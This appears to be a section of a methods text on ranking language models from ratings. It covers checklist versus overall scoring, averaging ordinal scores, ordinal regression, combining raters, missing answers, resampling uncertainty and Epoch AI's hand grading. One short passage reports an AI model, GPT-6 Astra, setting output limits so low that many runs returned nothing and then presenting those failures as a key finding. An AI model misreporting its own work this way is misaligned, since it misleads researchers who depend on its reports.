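Raters who give a single overall score have to decide for themselves how much each quality counts, and they may decide differently. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, using 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three language model judges scored 16 models, first with one overall score from 1 to 10 and then with the checklist, which had about 13 requirements for each conversation.

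| Method | Models with the same rank from both judges, in the pair that differed most | Average gap between neighboring models |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 7 of 16 | 2.24 points |
| All requirements | 14 of 16 | 2.22 points |
| Filtered requirements | 16 of 16 | 3.26 points |

With overall scores, the three judges disagreed about which model was best, even though the rank correlation between judges averaged 0.986. Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, and the other two judges ranked GPT-5.2 first.

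The change from 7 to 14 is good evidence that separate requirements make these judges' rankings more alike. The filtered result is weaker evidence, because the researchers used the same judges and models to choose which requirements to remove. One filter removed any requirement that the two best models failed and the worst one passed, so it discarded evidence against the existing ranking.

The gaps between models also widened largely because the filters reduced the total number of requirements. A requirement that every model passes, or every model fails, counts toward the total but doesn't separate the models. The filters removed 4,512 of 12,920 requirements. If all of those had been of this kind, the gaps would have grown by 54% without any change in the judges' verdicts. They actually grew by 47%.

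### The objection to averaging ordinal scores

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analyzed ordinal data treated the scores as measurements with equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ordinal ratings did not solve the problem.

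To see how a reversal happens, imagine that every answer has a quality that can take any value, and that raters turn it into a score using two cutoffs. Quality below 0 gets a 0, quality between 0 and 1 gets a 1, and anything higher gets a 2. Now compare a steady model with an uneven one whose average quality is higher, assuming that quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution:

| | Average quality | Standard deviation | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Mean score |
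|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 15.7% | 84.1% | 1.84 |
| Uneven model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15.9% | 15.0% | 69.1% | 1.53 |

The uneven model's best answers far exceed the upper cutoff but still score only 2, while its worst answers score 0. The steady model also has a larger share of answers at or above each score level, so changing the value of partial credit would not reverse the ranking.

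Whether the mean score ranks the two models correctly depends on the purpose of the ranking. For researchers who want to know the average quality, the ranking is wrong. But a patient gains little from an answer that is far better than a 2 requires and loses a lot from an answer that gets a 0, so the steady model is better for that patient and the ranking is correct.

### The defense of averaging

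*Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021), a statistics blog post, makes a more general argument. Knowing that a 2 is better than a 1 and a 1 is better than a 0 doesn't tell us whether X or Y is better, because each is ahead on part of the scale. If a few mathematical conditions hold, any consistent way of ranking all possible sets of scores amounts to giving each set a single number. That number doesn't have to be a mean, but choosing it always means deciding how many partly correct answers make up for a wrong one.

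Comparing models in pairs doesn't avoid the decision, and the results can go in circles. Here are three models' scores on three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Q | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Model R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Model P beats model Q on two questions out of three, Q beats model R on two, and R beats P on two, so we can't determine which model is best overall by counting wins. This is a drawback of the pairwise preferences that Su and colleagues recommended for factual correctness.

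The blog post defends averaging only in part, because it also criticizes researchers who let the software settle these trade-offs without any information about how bad each level is. By that reasoning, averaging scores of 0, 1 and 2 is acceptable if the researchers think a partly correct answer is worth half as much as a correct one. If they haven't considered this, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

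### Ordinal regression

Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models, a type of ordinal regression that estimates the cutoffs from the data instead of assuming equal steps. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on ordinal regression for psychologists. One version of the model is:

Chance of a score at or below a level = Φ(upper cutoff of that level − model effect − question effect − rater effect)

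Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The question effect adjusts for easy questions, the rater effect adjusts for lenient raters, and models are ranked by the model effect.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, compared ordinal models with linear ones. Using settings from six sets of human ratings, they simulated studies with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 raters per text. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a real difference, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the linear model with 100. However, they generated the scores with an ordinal model, which gave that method an advantage. Most of the ratings also used six-point scales, so the gain could be different on a three-point scale.

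Ordinal regression doesn't settle whether X or Y is better. If an ordered-probit regression assumes that both models' answers vary equally in quality, Y comes out slightly ahead. If it estimates a separate spread for each model, X's average quality is higher by about a tenth of X's standard deviation, and Y's answers vary only about a quarter as much as X's. Researchers still have to decide whether they prefer a higher average or fewer bad answers.

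### Combining raters

Suppose three raters score every answer, giving each of model P's answers 2, 2 and 0 and each of model Q's answers 1, 1 and 2. The models tie if researchers average the scores (1.33 each), but P ranks higher if they use the majority score (2 against 1), and Q ranks higher if they use the lowest score (1 against 0).

In their study of 28 systems that answered questions about hospital stays, Soni and Demner-Fushman tested how much the method of combining raters' labels matters. One method, Pyramid, turned the students' labels into numbers and added them up. For answering the question, "yes" was worth 2, "partially" 1 and "no" 0. For using the record and using general knowledge, "yes" was worth 1, "no" 0 and contradictory or incorrect material −1. The other method, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability and infers the most likely label.

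MACE and Pyramid ranked the systems similarly. For answering the question, their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.94, which means the two methods ordered about 97% of the 378 pairs of systems the same way. The lowest correlation was 0.69, for general knowledge, where they agreed on about 85% of pairs. Even when MACE used only one student's label per answer, its correlation with Pyramid for answering the question was 0.96.

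This is reassuring for anyone who needs only a rough ranking from 100 cases. But both methods used labels from the same students, so the comparison doesn't test whether other raters would rank the systems in the same order. The systems also varied widely in quality, which made most pairs easy to order.

The method had a much larger effect on how many answers received each label. The share labeled as contradicting the hospital record was 3.6% by majority vote and 14.0% by MACE. The choice of method would therefore greatly change a hospital's estimate of how often a chatbot gets patients' records wrong.

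A majority vote also needs a rule for ties. For 167 of the 2,800 answers, one student chose "yes", one "partially" and one "no". Pyramid gives these answers 3 points out of 6, the same as three votes of "partially". MACE's totals suggest that it classed most of them as "no".

### Different raters for different models

Severity can reverse a ranking if each rater grades only one model. In this example, model M is better than model N according to both raters:

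| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Model N | 1.1 | 1.4 |

If the strict rater grades only M and the lenient rater grades only N, N wins 1.4 to 1.2. Adding questions won't fix this, because the strict rater will grade the new ones just as strictly.

If both raters grade both models, any difference in how strictly they grade cancels out. When there are too many answers for that, each rater can grade an equal share of every model's answers. A rater may also favor one model, perhaps because of its style, and using the same raters for every model doesn't cancel out that preference. Howcroft and Rieser's statistical models include a separate term for it, but estimating it well requires a reasonable number of raters.

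### Missing answers

Some models return an empty reply or refuse to answer, and leaving these cases out can change which model ranks first. Suppose 8 of model X's 30 zeros were empty replies. X scored 120 points in total, so its mean over the remaining 92 answers is 1.304, just above model Y's 1.30.

A refusal is part of a model's behavior, so it should stay in the results under its own label. A lost connection gives no information about the model, so the researchers should ask the question again. If they can't, they can check whether the missing answers matter by scoring them all 0 and then all 2. X's mean would be between 1.20 and 1.36, so whether X or Y has the higher mean could depend on the missing answers.

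*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an unchecked error by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

### Uncertainty in a ranking

Resampling shows how easily a ranking could have come out differently. With 100 questions and a panel of raters, the steps are:

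1. Draw 100 questions at random, returning each one to the pool after drawing it, so that some come up twice and others not at all. Keep every model's answer to a question together.
2. Draw the same number of raters as in the panel in the same way, and keep all of a rater's scores together.
3. Recalculate every model's score and rank.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and count how often each model comes first.

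Like the resampling of whole answers for agreement figures, this keeps related scores together.

Y's 0.10 lead in mean score is uncertain. If X's and Y's scores on the same question are unrelated and only the questions are resampled, Y leads in about 83% of resamples, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead is −0.10 to 0.30. The interval is narrower if both models do badly on the same questions. The evidence is stronger for X's 15-point lead in fully correct answers (interval about 1 to 29 points) and Y's 25-point lead in answers that score at least 1 (15 to 35 points). The study would have good evidence that the models differ, but not that either has the higher mean.

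Resampling works poorly for very small panels. With three raters, one resample in nine draws the same person three times. For panels this small, it is better to show the ranking separately for each rater.

A ranking should also show which differences between models are not significant. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between DeepSeek and Qwen, or between Kimi and Doubao, but they still ranked the five chatbots from 1 to 5 in their table. Giving DeepSeek and Qwen a shared first place would have been more accurate.

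### Hand grading at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. The overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each field gets.

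Epoch also grades models by hand on work its own staff do. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted each task once. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which is the share of rubric items their work met, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

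In October, Mantell and Stewart reported slightly different index scores for the same two models, with GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166.

A model that ranks high on the index also can't necessarily do Epoch's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on tests of those two models and four others. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest index scores. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

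The October averages depend on partial credit. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye, Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or asked for revisions, if a person had submitted it. If Epoch had counted only acceptable work, the two leaders would have scored 0% instead of 65% and tied with much weaker models. The choice of tasks matters too. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

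Any difference between the index and the hand grading may come from the tasks rather than the grading. Epoch's tasks require models to gather context, use tools and exercise judgment, which many benchmarks don't test. Eleven tasks is also a small sample. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on their average gap would be about 13 points, so two models that tie at 65% may not be equally good.

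Another test of professional work shows that choosing which fields to include also weights the results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. Their 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The researchers left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect the most advanced models to matter less, so those fields have a weight of zero.

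To measure how much hand grading itself changes the ranking of models, someone would have to grade the same work twice, for example by having an automatic grader score the reports and charts that Epoch's staff had already graded.
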